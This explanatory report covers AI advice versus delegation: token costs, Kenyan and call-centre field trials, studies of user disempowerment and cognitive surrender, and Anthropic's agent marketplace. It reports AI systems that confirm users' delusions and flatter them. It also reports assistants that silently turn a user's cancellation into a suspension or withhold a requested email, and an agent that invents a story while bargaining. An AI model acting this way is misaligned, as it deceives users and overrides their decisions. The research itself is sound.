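Delegation usually costs more to provide than advice. AI companies measure usage in tokens, small pieces of text that a model reads or writes, including its internal reasoning. In Anthropic's June data on work conversations, building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation. An explanation used about a fifth of the median, so building one app used about as many tokens as 15 explanations. Types of output that gave Claude more autonomy also tended to use more tokens.

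Usage limits therefore first affect people who delegate tasks. Someone with a small allowance may be able to ask questions all week but run out halfway through a single long task. The consultancy Caribou argues that the next digital divide may lie both in whether people have access to AI and in how costs and subsidies shape their use of it.

Price can also determine who gets an agent first. In 2025 Perplexity offered a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $200 a month. On 9 July it launched Comet for $200 subscribers and some people on a waiting list. It began extending access to $20 subscribers on 13 August and opened Comet to everyone on 2 October, so people on the free tier could wait 12 weeks for the same agent. In 2026, Grok Bot's phone calls were still available only to paying subscribers.

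Paying doesn't remove every limit. Anthropic's paying customers can choose Opus, its most capable class of model in the March data, but they may switch to a cheaper one to avoid reaching their usage limits. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex agent, reports that OpenAI's staff have no such limits. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Uber spent its entire annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. That cap is still 75 times the price of a $20 subscription.

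### The token divide

Some writers think these differences will become a lasting new kind of inequality. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns of unequal access to intelligence itself. In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, he argues that falling prices alone won't close the gap.

In an article for Tech Policy Press, Kevin Frazier, who founded a nonprofit to help people get online, imagines the owner of a taqueria in Texas. Her landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer uses it to deny a claim, and her largest competitor uses it to undercut her prices. She has a free chatbot that times out. Frazier wants the government to pay for a minimum amount of AI use for every American, from any certified provider they choose.

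The main reply is that prices are falling quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $20 today would cost about $1.50 in a year and 12 cents in two. Fortune (2026) reported that the effective price customers paid for OpenAI's models fell 38% between 1 August and early September 2026, and the price for Anthropic's fell 22%.

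But companies have been spending more as token prices fall, because they find more work for the models to do. A lower price for the same level of ability also helps less when two sides compete. If a patient only wants to understand her bill, last year's best model may be good enough, and she benefits when it becomes cheap. If her agent has to negotiate with the insurer's, the insurer can use the same price cuts to buy a better model or run more copies.

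A free allowance also wouldn't help everyone. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) argues that most people don't know what to do with the most advanced AI even where it is free. They may need training or help from a person before more tokens help them. Cost may not be the main obstacle for businesses either. Appel and colleagues found that customers used the API for expensive tasks more often than for cheap ones, and thought that capability mattered more than price. But their data cover only paying customers and leave out anyone put off by the price.

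### Choosing not to delegate

Some people could hand over a task but prefer to do it themselves with advice. Others would like to delegate but can't afford an agent, have used up their allowance or don't know how. Both groups usually appear in usage data as people getting advice.

Anthropic's experienced users look more like the first group, because they knew Claude well and still chose to work through tasks with it. Women in Anthropic's survey automated about seven percentage points less than men in similar occupations and spent more active time in chat. They are harder to place because this could reflect a preference for collaboration, or differences in the help and time they had to learn the newer tools. Women also made up only 12% of the sample.

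About 60% of the people who adopted Comet's agent during the 15-week study did so in the last three weeks, after Perplexity had made it free to everyone. Publicity and the product's growing popularity may explain some of the increase, but the price and the waiting list had probably kept many of these people out. Users in the first group made, on average, nine times as many agent requests as those who joined after the general release, though the first group also had up to five times as long to make them.

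How much people lose by having only advice depends partly on how good the advice is, which field experiments in Kenya and at a call centre have tested. It also depends on what they can do when advice isn't enough. For example, a patient may prefer to work through a bill with a chatbot, but if the insurer stops answering her calls, she has to keep calling unless she can hand the bill to an agent.

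## An AI business adviser in Kenya and one in a call centre

In 2023, researchers gave small-business owners in Kenya free access to an AI adviser. On average it made no detectable difference to their revenue and profit. But businesses that had been struggling did nearly 10% worse than similar ones without it, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. At a large software company, by contrast, an AI tool that suggested replies to customer-support workers helped the least skilled workers most and did little for the best.

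Both tools only gave advice, so the two studies are evidence about whether AI advice widens or narrows gaps in outcomes, the third level of the digital divide. Neither study included a group that delegated the work itself to AI. Both used models that are now several generations old.

### A business adviser on WhatsApp

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report on 640 owners of small businesses, including farms, food stalls, clothes shops and internet cafes. They recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI, then randomly gave 322 of them the AI adviser and sent the other 318 links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. The guides worked as a placebo, since earlier research had found that simply sending people training material does nothing for their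 businesses.

The adviser ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and owners texted it over WhatsApp. Otis and colleagues instructed it to answer each question with three to five easy strategies, numbered so that an owner could type "3" to hear more about the third. They warned owners that some of the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow. Of the 322 owners, 281 sent it at least one message.

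Owners reported their sales and profits in four surveys over about twelve weeks, and the researchers combined the figures into one index of performance. The average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had planned to compare owners who started above the median with those who started below it, and the effects on these two groups differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results typically vary between businesses).

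The loss among struggling owners is better established than the gain among successful ones. If the adviser had no effect on successful owners, chance alone would produce a difference as large as theirs about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% cut-off. For struggling owners, the probability was below 1%. The owners reported all the sales and profit figures themselves.

### Why the advice hurt some owners

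Otis and colleagues had every message and found little sign that the struggling owners asked worse questions. Struggling owners sent 19 messages on average and successful ones 16, on much the same topics. In a 2024 version of the paper, the researchers also trained a program to predict from an owner's questions whether the owner was struggling or successful. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

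The two groups also got similar advice. The median owner in each received 15 suggestions, and the program could not identify an owner's group from the AI's answers either. Neither group ignored the advice. In both, owners were more likely to use a word when later describing changes to their business if it had appeared in the AI's advice to them, even after the researchers allowed for the words in the owners' questions.

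Struggling and successful owners differed in which suggestions they acted on. When describing recent changes, 41% of struggling owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Successful owners showed no such increase. They were more likely to credit the AI with a change, and they described their changes in less common words, which suggests plans more specific to their businesses. One started renting out gaming accessories in an internet cafe, and another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts.

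A discount can easily reduce a shop's profit. Suppose a shop buys soap for 80 shillings a bar and sells it for 100. If the owner cuts the price by 10%, her profit on each bar halves, and she has to sell twice as many bars to earn the same amount. But discounts and advertising can't be bad ideas for every business, because 55% of the successful owners without the adviser mentioned them too. The researchers think such advice hurts when it doesn't suit the business, and that struggling owners were worse at telling when it did.

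Two of the conversations they published show what this judgment can involve. The owner of a fast-food joint beside a minibus terminus, one of the successful group, asked how to beat the competition. The AI's suggestions included unusual dishes, a loyalty scheme and community events. The owner objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that customers on low incomes might not pay for them. When the AI recommended asking customers for feedback, the owner pointed out that many were passengers passing through. The AI adjusted its advice each time, and the owner tried a special menu that brought in "quite fair" returns.

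A milk seller from the struggling group asked what else to sell and picked other dairy products from the AI's list. The seller couldn't find a reliable supplier, customers didn't like the new products, and yoghurt failed. The AI then suggested cheese and milk-based desserts. It had also recommended testing a small quantity first, so the advice wasn't reckless. The two conversations show how much the AI depended on owners to tell it what was wrong with its ideas, though they can't explain a result across hundreds of businesses.

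In the economic model of the investor, the adviser knew the right answer and the listener didn't, but in Kenya each side knew only part of it. The AI could list things that shops in general do, while the owner knew the street, the customers and how much cash was in the till. An owner who couldn't combine the AI's list with that local knowledge might have been better off without the list.

This explanation is plausible but less secure than the trial's main result. The researchers looked for it after seeing the figures, and the measures they had chosen beforehand, such as management practices and time management, showed no consistent pattern. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues gave a different explanation, that struggling owners asked for help with harder tasks, but they later dropped it. They did not test whether the discounts caused the losses. Struggling owners may have chosen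 badly, or lacked the money or skill to carry out better ideas.

### Suggested replies for support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines, where they answered technical questions from small American businesses in text chats that averaged 40 minutes. During each chat, an AI tool built on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model than the one used in Kenya, suggested what to write next. Workers could edit or ignore its suggestions.

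The company introduced the tool gradually instead of choosing at random who would get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the tool's effect from this staggered rollout, so their causal evidence is somewhat weaker than a randomised trial's. But the company assigned chats to workers at random, so easier customers are unlikely to explain the better results.

With the tool, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained 30%. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled and experienced workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

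Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed on the habits of the best workers. It learned from examples instead of written rules, so it could pick up ways of calming a customer or diagnosing a fault that nobody had put in a manual. After the tool arrived, less skilled workers' messages became more like skilled workers' messages, which fits this account. The best workers had less to gain from advice that resembled what they already did.

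### When advice narrows the gap

A support worker sees a suggested reply on the screen and only has to decide whether to send it. If a customer can't log in, the tool may suggest checking the caps lock key, and the worker soon learns whether that solved the problem. The company also measures how long each worker's chats take and how many problems they resolve, and a manager reviews their work with them every week. A business owner who cuts prices may wait a month to see the effect on profit, and by then a competitor may have closed or a supplier may have raised its prices.

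Business owners in Kenya had to choose among AI suggestions of very uneven value. Otis and colleagues argue that earlier experiments mostly used well-defined tasks on which the AI's suggestions were all helpful or all harmful, so it mattered less which one a person picked. The choice matters a great deal when one suggestion might raise profit by 10% and another might cut it by 10%.

The support tool sometimes offered nothing when it had too few past examples of a problem. But the Kenyan adviser had instructions to ask about the business and then offer three to five strategies, however little the owner had told it, so weak suggestions appeared in the same numbered format as good ones.

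Finally, the software company chose the support tool for a job it understood and could measure. If the tool had slowed its workers down, managers would probably have noticed. Nobody checked the adviser for the Kenyan owners, who had to judge for themselves whether it was any good. Some kept using it although it was apparently costing them money, and the researchers don't know why.

These differences make it reasonable to expect advice to narrow gaps when nearly all of it is good, and to widen them when people have to find the good advice themselves. But the two studies also differ in country, model and kind of work, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The weakest workers also don't always gain most on narrow tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers three field studies of fairly simple tasks, including one in telemarketing. Productivity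 rose in all three, but the results differed on who benefited.

### Control over the tool and over the work

Neither study measured control directly, but each tool's setup gives some indication of it. The Kenyan owners, like other advised users, had nearly complete control over their adviser. Struggling owners lost income despite this control, which left them with less money for rent, stock or another attempt. Successful owners had the same control and may have gained both money and ideas.

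The support workers had less say. Their employer chose the tool, the goal and the measures of success, so they were managed persons as well as advised users. Novices still gained a good deal. When software outages cut off the suggestions, workers did better than they had before the tool arrived, especially those who had followed its advice closely, so they had apparently learned from it. Customers were also more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new workers quit.

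The most skilled workers fared worse. They followed the tool's suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if the best workers contribute fewer ideas, there will be less to train future versions of the tool on. An expert whose methods are available to every novice may also be easier to replace. The study has no data on wages or on whom the company hired, so it can't show whether workers shared in the gains or whether the experts lost bargaining power.

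### Newer trials

The much better models available now may give fewer bad suggestions, but someone still has to tell them that a food stall's customers are mostly passing through. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, a 2026 article for MIT Sloan Management Review, the Kenya researchers suggest giving the AI an owner's accounts and details of local competitors, and adding warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins. One of them, David Holtz, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice. The AI adviser cost only a few dollars per owner.

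Results are not yet available from trials that could show whether the Kenyan result still holds. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) is a registered trial in which entrepreneurs in Kampala get an AI mentor to help them understand their customers and increase demand. In Tanzania, Innovations for Poverty Action and its partners are testing voice-based training and an AI voice chatbot with 1,200 business owners in a trial that runs until the end of December 2026.

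Two other recent trials have results, but they tested different kinds of help. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) showed some of 515 fast-growing start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The start-ups that saw these examples found 44% more uses for AI than the rest. This information about where to use AI is close to what many of the Kenyan owners lacked, but the start-ups were already growing fast.

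*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) tested practice instead of advice. Students who had practised with an AI system scored 67.6% on a business plan, against 60.5% for those who had not. If practice improves judgment, it might help the people whom advice alone did not help. But the trial had only 52 students, and a better plan does not necessarily make a shop more profitable.

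### What a delegation arm would test

A delegation arm in the Kenya study would have given a third group of owners an AI agent that chose a strategy and carried out as much of it as software can. The agent could have changed prices, ordered stock and placed advertisements, while people still did physical work such as cooking. Comparing this group with the advised owners would have shown what happens when the AI makes the choices.

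If struggling owners lost money because they picked the wrong suggestions, an agent that picked better ones would help them. But it might hold back successful owners, who may choose better than the agent does. If the agent raised everyone's profit by 5%, struggling owners would gain 5% instead of losing nearly 10% with advice, while successful owners would gain 5% instead of 15%. The gap between the two groups would narrow. If the agent offered discounts at every business, both groups could lose money.

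There is a little evidence on how an AI does when it makes all the decisions. According to the 2026 article, Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in full control of a small vending business in its San Francisco office. The model sold some items at a loss and gave others away, and the shop was soon losing money. This was one shop run by an old model, with no human shopkeeper for comparison.

The equivalent in the call centre would be an AI that answered customers itself. Keeping a worker in the conversation may not improve the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 experiments in which, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But a novice whose chats the AI handled would have no chance to learn from its suggestions, and might struggle during an outage. A trial could test this by switching the AI off at the end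 and seeing what the workers, or the Kenyan owners, could still do.

Researchers would also have to account for people who refuse to delegate. Buteau summarises a June 2026 working paper by Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning on 199 start-up founders, whose willingness to hand work to AI mattered as much as their beliefs about what it could do. If the best shopkeepers turned the agent down, the owners who used it would look worse than average even if it had helped them all. A fair trial would choose at random who was offered the agent, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't.

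## How people who ask AI for advice come to follow it

The struggling shopkeepers in Kenya were free to ignore the advice that apparently cost them money. In *Two models for agentic AI*, an essay in Gulf Times, the economist and 2024 Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu argues that AI should protect this freedom by advising people and leaving them to act, because they then stay in charge of their decisions. Experiments and chat records only partly support him. Many people adopt an AI's answer with little checking, and some send AI-written messages unchanged, but in other cases advice barely alters what people do.

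### The case for AI that only advises

Acemoglu expects good advice to improve many decisions, since people often decide on impulse or with poor information. But he wants their own motives to remain the stronger influence. He quotes David Hume's remark that reason should be the slave of the passions, and adds that passion reflects purpose and may help people cope with a complex world.

He objects to agents that decide for people partly because people learn by making choices and seeing how they turn out, so someone who hands every decision to an agent will learn less. He also expects an industry that mainly builds autonomous agents to automate more jobs, which would prevent prosperity from being widely shared.

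The objection he considers most important concerns bargaining. Suppose a part costs a supplier $60 to make and is worth $100 to the only firm that might buy it. Any price in between benefits both companies, but the buyer could insist on paying $61, and the supplier might have to accept. Most human buyers don't push this hard, because they worry about their reputation or lack the nerve. A company could train an AI agent never to give way. An AI adviser might recommend the same tactic, but a person would still decide whether to use it.

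Acemoglu argues that the people and companies with the most hard-nosed agents would at first gain at others' expense. Giving everyone such an agent wouldn't help, because two agents that never back down would sometimes fail to reach a deal that both sides wanted.

The essay presents no data, and it compares a reliable adviser with an agent trained to be aggressive. A developer could also train an agent to bargain fairly, and a buyer who takes every hard line her adviser recommends will bargain much as the aggressive agent would have. So the case for advice depends heavily on what people do with it. Most research on how people use AI advice compares people who received it with people who didn't, or good advice with bad. These studies can test whether advised users decide for themselves, but not whether they have more control than users who delegate.

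### Signs of disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale study of how everyday AI use might disempower people, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, define people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

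They give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could persuade her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into putting economic needs above conservation when she doesn't believe they matter more. Or she could be short of time and let it draft a public comment that doesn't reflect her views.

A transcript rarely shows what users value or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user. They looked separately for signs that it had, such as the user expressing regret.

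| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | Most common form | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI could leave the user with false beliefs | Agreeing with what the user already suspects | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | Verdicts on someone's character | None found |
| Action | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | Complete scripts to use as written | 0.018% |

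As in Anthropic's usage reports, Claude read the conversations. One version filtered out irrelevant ones, and a stronger version rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In tests, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of moderate would pass even if the human had chosen mild. The filter wrongly discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

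Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common in conversations on personal subjects than on technical ones. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use.

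In the conversations with potential for reality distortion, Claude endorsed suspicions that users brought more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. Some users believed that colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. These users then came back with larger claims, which Claude also confirmed.

### Messages sent word for word

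Some users relied on Claude in their love lives, with single conversations running from 50 to more than 100 exchanges. Claude wrote their messages, including the emojis, and told them when to send each one, such as after three or four hours. The users asked what to say, appeared to send the text with little or no change, and returned for the next instruction.

Formally, these people were only receiving advice, since Claude could not contact anyone and they pressed "send" themselves. But Claude had chosen the words, the timing and the strategy, so the advice had become delegation. The users did only the last of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues separated, which is carrying out the action. An agent with access to their phones would have saved them some copying without taking over much more of the decision.

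In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives and people they were dating messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some messages had made a conflict worse or led the other person to block the user. This is stronger evidence than a rating of potential, because the users themselves judged that they had acted against their wishes.

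Sharma and colleagues could count such cases only when a user returned to the same conversation and said so. They think the true rates are probably higher, because some users never notice the harm and others don't tell Claude about it. The figures also depend on imperfect AI ratings, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

### Why deference and lost skill don't count by themselves

Under this definition, a person can follow every suggestion and still not be disempowered. Sharma and colleagues compare the user with a patient. A doctor controls access to treatment and shapes what the patient understands about her illness, which creates potential for disempowerment. She is actually disempowered if the doctor's actions don't fit what she considers best for herself.

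They treat lost skill similarly. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where she wants. Losing a skill is disempowering only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on it.

This sensibly avoids counting everyone who finds AI useful as a victim, but it leaves out part of meaningful control, the ability to stop using the AI. A patient who has forgotten how to write an insurance appeal would find it hard to stop, yet she isn't situationally disempowered as long as the AI's letters express what she means. Sharma and colleagues do track dependence, but as something that may make disempowerment more likely.

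### Higher ratings and a rise over time

Users can give Claude's responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and in those where the user had apparently adopted a false belief. It was well below average in conversations with signs that the user regretted an action. Users therefore seem to give harmful conversations lower ratings mainly after they have noticed the harm.

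AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest had little effect on the share of such replies.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a separate experiment that suggests why users might like these conversations. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI or used no AI. Participants generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the flattering AI than among those who used the neutral one, a small effect. Feeling understood explained more of this difference than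 feeling certain did.

The potential for disempowerment also rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in a sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued over several months instead of happening all at once. Conversations about personal subjects became more common, but that can't fully explain the increase because rates also rose within those subjects.

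Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or people may have left fewer ratings about simple mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, so that personal conversations made up more of the sample. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

### How far advice moves people

Chat records can't show what people would have done without the AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the company Limbic had 2,302 UK residents talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI and had been told to treat its advice with caution.

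Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group, so these conversations raised the figure by about 16 percentage points. Even when the advice was time-consuming, consequential or hard to reverse, over 60% reported following it. Giving GPT-4o personal details about the user raised the rate from 74% to 78%.

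Following advice needn't mean losing control, and Luettgau and colleagues found that very little of this advice was potentially harmful. But at the follow-up, the people who received it reported no higher well-being than people who had chatted about hobbies.

People are more selective in some decisions about money. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) gave 400 South Korean employees either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation for their pension investments. The typical person who changed their portfolio made only about half of the recommended adjustment and also made other changes. Even so, the advice they got affected how much risk they took. Two leading models also gave substantially different recommendations when given identical information, so the choice of chatbot could affect a person's retirement savings.

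In another experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. People who first discussed it with ChatGPT gave £26 on average, those who talked to another person gave £28, and those without advice gave £30. Chance could explain these differences, though a modest effect is still possible.

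Participants nevertheless rated ChatGPT as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. One reason they didn't give more to charity may be that ChatGPT adapted to them. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave away the whole £97 all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £37, almost the same as for the human advisers. It also endorsed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. An adviser like this may change few minds, but it gives people little help in spotting their own mistakes.

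### Cognitive surrender

Questions with a right answer make it easier to see when people stop checking. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that tempt people into a quick mistake. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

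In the first of three experiments, 238 people could consult a chatbot on each of seven puzzles, and another 121 had no AI. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, at random.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 46% |
| AI available and right | 71% |
| AI available and wrong | 32% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own judgment. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still thinking about the result.

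The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone also got more than half of the puzzles wrong and many would have made the same mistake. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure. People with access to the chatbot were also 12 points more confident in their answers on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

People who followed wrong answers behaved much like the listener in the economic model who believes whatever her adviser says. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust in AI more than tripled the odds of following a wrong answer, while the same increase in fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) cut the odds by about three-quarters. Across the three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were also less affected. As in Kenya, the same advice did more harm to people who were worse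 at rejecting it.

In the Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues also found that signs of actual disempowerment were more common among users who treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave didn't test whether a chatbot's humanlike manner causes surrender.

### Writing with a biased assistant

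Biased writing assistants can influence people who never asked for advice. In a 2023 experiment, most people who wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of an issue didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing this way "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). Participants wrote about issues like the death penalty and whether felons should vote, while an autocomplete tool suggested text that supported one side. Their views moved about half a point towards that side on a 1-to-5 scale, even when they hadn't accepted the tool's suggestions, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete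 Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed people's attitudes more than written arguments did, and that they affected people of all political leanings. The researchers set the bias themselves, and anyone who runs such a tool, including a company selling a product, could do the same.

### Whether warnings and feedback help

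Warning people about the autocomplete tool's bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, incentives and feedback worked better. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and immediately learned whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20% in the control group.

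Even so, they solved only 46% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% without AI. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. People can learn which suggestions to distrust from feedback on each answer, but not from a general warning. But nobody can mark an opinion on the death penalty right or wrong, and a person who follows career advice may wait years to learn how it turned out.

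Interfaces that prompt users to examine an AI's advice can also reduce overreliance, according to a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that Wei Yang cites in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026).

### Testing whether chatbots support users' agency

Developers could also change how the chatbot responds. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six kinds of behaviour that might help users stay in charge:

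- asking clarifying questions
- not manipulating the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- keeping social boundaries

One AI model wrote 3,000 test messages as a simulated user, and another graded the replies of 25 chatbot models against a list of faults. In the tests on important decisions, the simulated user asks the chatbot to make a major life choice and promises to act on the answer. The first drafts of these tests were too easy because every model left the decision to the user, so Sturgeon and colleagues added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress.

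In tests, chatbots showed low-to-moderate support for users' agency overall. Anthropic's models scored highest on average but lowest on leaving users' values alone. In the tests about values, the user holds an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money, and the chatbot loses marks for steering the user towards the benefit.

The benchmark measures what a chatbot writes, and no real user acts on the reply. Sturgeon and colleagues also discourage developers from trying to maximise the score. An experienced user may want an immediate answer instead of clarifying questions, and people disagree about whether a chatbot that agrees to be someone's companion reduces that person's agency.

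### A final choice without control

A user who has made up her own mind can still lose control when she asks the AI to put her decision into words. Yang tested this on 360 people in an imaginary investment scenario. In it, each person had put $10,000 into a start-up and worked with an AI assistant on a letter encouraging others to invest. After another investor pulled out, all of them chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling their investment. The assistant followed a script, and Yang randomly varied its reply.

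The assistant wrote 60 participants the letter they had asked for, cancelling the investment, and 53 sent it. It wrote another 60 a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. These participants could read the whole letter, ask for changes or decline to send it. Forty-five sent the suspension, seven had it corrected and sent a cancellation, and eight sent nothing. Participants in this group were no more likely than those in the first to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

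Some of the 45 may have been happy with the suspension, since 34 said afterwards that it was what they wanted. In the first group, whose assistant had done nothing to encourage suspending, 43% also ended up preferring it. The clearest failures are the other 11 cases, in which people had sent a suspension letter but still said they wanted to cancel.

Real models can make the same kind of change. Yang had six of them help a simulated company founder think through a stock market listing. The founder then decided to stay private and asked for an email to tell the board. Only 9 of 90 replies did so. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause or delay instead.

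Yang concludes that having the final say over an AI's draft does not by itself give people control over what the draft does. The people who sent the wrong letter had formal control, since nothing went out without their approval, but the assistant had determined what they were approving. Yang recommends that an assistant disclose any important change separately from the letter and get explicit approval for it.

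However, interrupting people to check can make them less likely to finish the task. Before writing anything, the assistant in another version of the experiment asked participants whether they wanted its opinion. Every letter these participants sent was a true cancellation, but only 61% sent one, compared with 88% of those whose assistant did as they asked.

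## Bargaining through AI agents of unequal quality

People in Yang's experiment could read a letter before it went out. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees gave up that kind of review and let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. In some of the markets, Anthropic secretly gave part of the group a weaker agent. These people got worse prices, and most of them don't seem to have noticed. In a separate experiment, people bargained using the same AI as an adviser and as a delegate. Groups earned most when they could delegate, but more than twice as many people preferred the adviser as preferred the delegate.

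### A market with no people in it

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a week-long classified-ads market in the company's San Francisco office. Each volunteer first spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave the agent $100 to spend.

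The agents traded in the workplace chat program Slack. Software picked them in random order to take turns, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They never consulted their owners, even to confirm a sale. The owners therefore had less control than the observer on Feng and colleagues' scale, who can switch the agent off.

Anthropic ran four of these markets at once, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants could watch one market of each kind, but they didn't know how the markets differed or which one would count. Anthropic revealed that the real market was an all-Opus one only after participants had filled in a survey. They then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

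In the real market, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Two others arranged for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, although one of them made up a story about moving house. Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

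### What the stronger model was worth

Models were assigned to people at random in the mixed markets, so differences in the results reflect the models and not just the people using them. People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku, with the same seller and buyer both times.

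Suppose two Haiku agents would agree on $12 for a lamp. Anthropic's estimates imply these prices for the other pairings:

| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku seller** | $12.00 | $9.55 |
| **Opus seller** | $14.68 | $12.23 |

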